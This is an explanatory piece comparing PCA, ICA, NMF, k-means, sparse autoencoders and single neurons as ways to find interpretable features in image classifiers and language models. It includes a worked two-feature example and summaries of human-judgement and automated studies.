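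With 16 components per layer, ICA found all 14 expected features and PCA found 11. PCA missed frequency in the first layer and the green/red contrast in both the first and second layers.

This is fairly weak evidence that ICA is better. The researchers judged the images themselves and knew which features they hoped to see. They looked for seven features in 16 rows of images for each method, but did not check how often those features would seem to appear by chance in random directions. The list of features may also be unfair to PCA, because it came from looking at neurons. A PC that showed some other recognisable feature would not have counted.

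### How a component mixes two features

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed the angle because PCs have to be perpendicular to each other. A small example shows how this can mix features. Suppose a layer has two units and represents two features, stripes and redness. Their strengths, s and r, vary independently with a variance of 1. Stripes activate only the first unit, but redness activates both:

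unit 1 = s + 0.5r, unit 2 = 0.87r.

The two features' directions are 60° apart. The covariance matrix has 1.25 and 0.75 on its diagonal and 0.43 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The first PC lies halfway between the two features, and the value along it is 0.87(s + r), where s is stripiness and r is redness. The second PC is perpendicular to the first, and the value along it is 0.5(r − s). Images along the first PC become stripier and redder together, while images along the second become redder and less stripy. Neither PC shows one feature alone, but both rows of images change smoothly, so a participant in the AlexNet study could have told them from shuffled rows.

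The amount of mixing depends on both the angle between the features and their variances.

| Angle between features | Variance of stripes and redness | Variance along the two PCs | Correlation of each PC with its closest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 60° | 4 and 1 | 4.3 and 0.7 | 0.96 |
| 90° | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | undetermined |

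PCs can therefore match features well even when the features are not perpendicular, provided that one varies much more than the other.

The last row of the table shows a separate problem. If two perpendicular features have equal variance, so does every other direction in their plane, and PCA cannot single out the features. Nearly equal variances, which are common in the tail of a slowly decaying spectrum, cause almost as much trouble. Suppose the true variances are 1.02 and 1, and an analyst uses 2,500 images. Chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 between the two features in a sample of this size, which is enough to turn the first PC 32° away from the higher-variance feature. Low-variance PCs are therefore especially likely to be mixtures of features.

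ICA can separate stripes from redness in the 60° example unless their strengths are both normally distributed. In that case, the activations form an ellipse that many other pairs of features could have produced, so no method can recover the right pair from the activations alone. NMF may fail to recover the features even when their strengths are never negative. The activations then fill the wedge between the two features' directions, and NMF can describe them perfectly using either those directions or the axes of the two units.

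### More features than dimensions

A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. There are then too few PCs for each feature to have its own, so some PCs have to mix features. For example, a two-unit layer could represent three features whose directions are 120° apart. If the features are equally strong and equally common, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA would return two arbitrary axes. A sparse autoencoder can learn more than two directions, so it could find all three features, as long as they seldom occur together.

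PCA may have missed the green/red contrast in InceptionV1 because of mild crowding. Colours of equal brightness differ in only two dimensions, so four colour contrasts can't all be perpendicular unless they also differ in their spatial pattern.

An experiment on layer width in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* fits this account. The researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, widened conv5 from 256 to 768 units and trained the network to recognise scenes. The widened network was about as accurate as the standard AlexNet, but they could match many more distinct concepts to single units. One explanation is that features that shared units in the narrow layer had their own units in the wider one. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts.

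### The case for neurons

A direction picked at random usually means less to people than a single neuron does. The main evidence comes from the same paper, which uses a collection of images in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method marks the areas where its activation is among the highest 0.5%, then compares them with the areas that carry each label:

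score = area in both / area in either.

A unit counts as a detector for the concept it matches best if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, but changing it didn't alter how the networks ranked. People also checked the units by eye and accepted a short description for 194 of the 256 in conv5.

The researchers then rotated the activations of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new axis was a random mixture of all 256 units. The number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. The number also fell in ten repetitions on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The rotation doesn't destroy information, and when the researchers retrained the fully connected layers, accuracy was almost the same with rotated activations (51.7%) as with the original ones (51.9%).

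This is strong evidence that neurons match recognisable features better than arbitrary directions do, but it doesn't test PCA. In a random direction through 256 dimensions, even the unit with the largest weight typically accounts for only 3–4% of the squared weights, so almost any feature is diluted. PCs follow the correlations between units, so they could do much better. The scoring also uses only the highest activations, so it would miss whatever a PC represents at its negative end.

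Neurons probably have the advantage because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. A rectifier can remove weak signals from one unit without affecting the others, but it cannot do this for a mixture of units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* also gives a formal argument for this explanation.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make a related case for language models. They studied the MLPs, or fully connected parts, of Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test used unfinished sentences such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the neurons with the highest estimates, and fixed all others at their average values. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, the share that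 survives is

(m with only the kept neurons − m with none) / (m with all neurons − m with none).

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference. Preserving it with sparse autoencoders took about as many learned directions. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they used the MLPs' outputs, which are weighted sums of the neurons, as when they used the neurons themselves. They think this is because no nonlinearity acts on each output separately. But there are also 14,336 neurons for every 4,096 outputs, so the neurons provide 3.5 times as many directions as the output space has dimensions. In this respect the neurons, unlike AlexNet's conv5 units, resemble a sparse autoencoder's directions.

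Even a small set of neurons can be hard for people to understand. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked out by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions. Some of these seem to have clear roles. For example, changing the strength of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. But the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They didn't include PCA in the comparison.

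### Neurons and learned directions in human tests

In tests on image classifiers, people found learned directions easier to interpret than neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) reports three online experiments that recruited 481 people, of whom 392 met the criteria for inclusion. Each person saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron or learned direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images. They had to pick the new image that belonged with the first nine.

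The learned directions came from non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and ran NMF on the whole layer's activations to find ten directions. They used the direction that was most often the strongest across those images.

Someone who sees no pattern has a 50% chance of picking the right image. If people either see the pattern or guess, an accuracy of p means they saw the pattern in a fraction 2p − 1 of the trials. The last column of the table applies this correction.

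| Experiment | Accuracy, neurons | Accuracy, NMF | Pattern seen, neurons and NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 58% and 67% |
| 2: ResNet-50, similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% | 52% and 70% |
| 3: VGG-16, similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% | 54% and 63% |

If the nine activating images all show monkeys and the contrasting ones don't, a participant can succeed by looking for a monkey, without noticing the pattern that activates the neuron. To prevent this, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images with the same or related subjects in the second and third experiments. The advantage of NMF in ResNet-50 grew, which makes it less likely that it came from participants recognising the subject, although Colin and colleagues think the control only partly worked.

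Accuracy rose with depth in both networks for the NMF directions but showed no significant trend for neurons. The NMF directions also influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so people weren't simply recognising patterns that had no effect on the output.

However, the selection procedure somewhat favours NMF. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, NMF can split these into two directions, and participants see only the more common one. The images then look more alike, but they explain only part of what the neuron does. The 80 directions for each network also come from 80 separate NMF runs, so the results don't show how recognisable a single set of directions for a whole layer would be.

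Colin and colleagues tested NMF, not PCA. They chose NMF over sparse autoencoders because its directions can't contain negative values, which never occur after a rectifier, and because its results depend less on settings. Their experiments and the AlexNet study support the view that combinations of neurons can be easier to recognise than single neurons, but they don't show which method finds the best combinations.

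### PCA compared directly with NMF and clustering

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, tested PCA, NMF and k-means with human participants. K-means groups similar activation vectors and represents each group by its average. The researchers applied each method to one class of images at a time, using activation vectors from every position in the last convolutional layer.

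They first measured how well each method preserves the network's predictions. They reduced the activations to between 5 and 50 directions, reconstructed the original activations as closely as possible, and passed the result through the rest of the network. PCA preserved the predictions best. NMF was a close second but fell further behind as the number of directions grew, and K-means was clearly the worst.

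Participants then saw an image with one area highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images showed the same concept. They also described each concept in one or two words, so the researchers could check whether different people described it similarly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the NMF directions are more interpretable than those from PCA or k-means.

The display probably favours NMF because it highlights only the areas with high values. An NMF direction runs from absent to strongly present, so its high values show everything it represents. A PC has two ends, and if one represents fur and the other grass, the display shows only one of them. The smooth rows in the AlexNet study suit PCs better because each row runs from one end of a direction to the other. In the Gabor test, the rows may have hidden what NMF had found.

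In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) describe PCA, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and k-means as ways to approximate a table of activations A by a product UVᵀ. V holds the directions, and each row of U holds the amount of each direction used for one image. PCA requires the directions to be perpendicular, NMF forbids negative numbers in U and V, and k-means allows each image only one direction. Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme, with a neural network computing U.

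They compared PCA, NMF and k-means on the last hidden layer of three image classifiers, separately for each of ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the averages for ResNet-50.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of amounts that are zero | Instability between subsets of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

PCA has the smallest error, as expected, but every image needs some amount of every PC, so a complete explanation of a single photograph has to include all of them. With NMF, a typical image needs just over half of the directions, and the error is only slightly larger.

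The figures for instability are harder to interpret. Fel and colleagues extracted directions from different subsets of the images, paired them up and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The NMF and k-means directions contain no negative numbers here, so even unrelated ones can have a high similarity. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with about 0 if the numbers are between −1 and 1. A PC can also come out reversed in a new sample without changing its meaning. PCs may still be less stable, because those that explain nearly equal variance rotate easily, but the measure probably exaggerates the difference.

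Fel and colleagues add that PCA can overlook a feature that all images of a class share. If every photograph of a dog shows its head similarly, the head contributes little variance and may not appear in any leading PC. NMF doesn't subtract the mean, so it can keep such a feature. This is less of a problem when PCA uses images from many classes, as in most of the experiments that count components, because some images then contain a dog's head and others don't.

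### An automated comparison that includes sparse autoencoders

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* compares neurons with directions found by PCA, ICA, NMF, k-means and a sparse autoencoder in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. For each neuron or direction, the researchers took the five images that activate it most and used another neural network to measure how similar those images look. K-means had the highest average score, and it did about equally well with 128, 256 and 512 clusters for a layer of 256 units.

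K-means has an advantage on this test because it groups images with similar activations, and such images often look alike. The test doesn't show that a direction represents a single feature, because five nearly identical photographs can share a colour, a shape and a background. When k-means describes a layer, it also assigns each image to only one group, so it can score highly on this test and still describe most photographs poorly.

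The automated score is also only a rough substitute for human judgement. The researchers checked their similarity measure against people's choices in an earlier experiment on ImageNet networks. It predicted those choices moderately well for early layers, reaching up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but less well for later layers. They therefore limited most of their analysis to an early layer, whereas the human tests by Colin and colleagues found that learned directions helped most in deeper layers.
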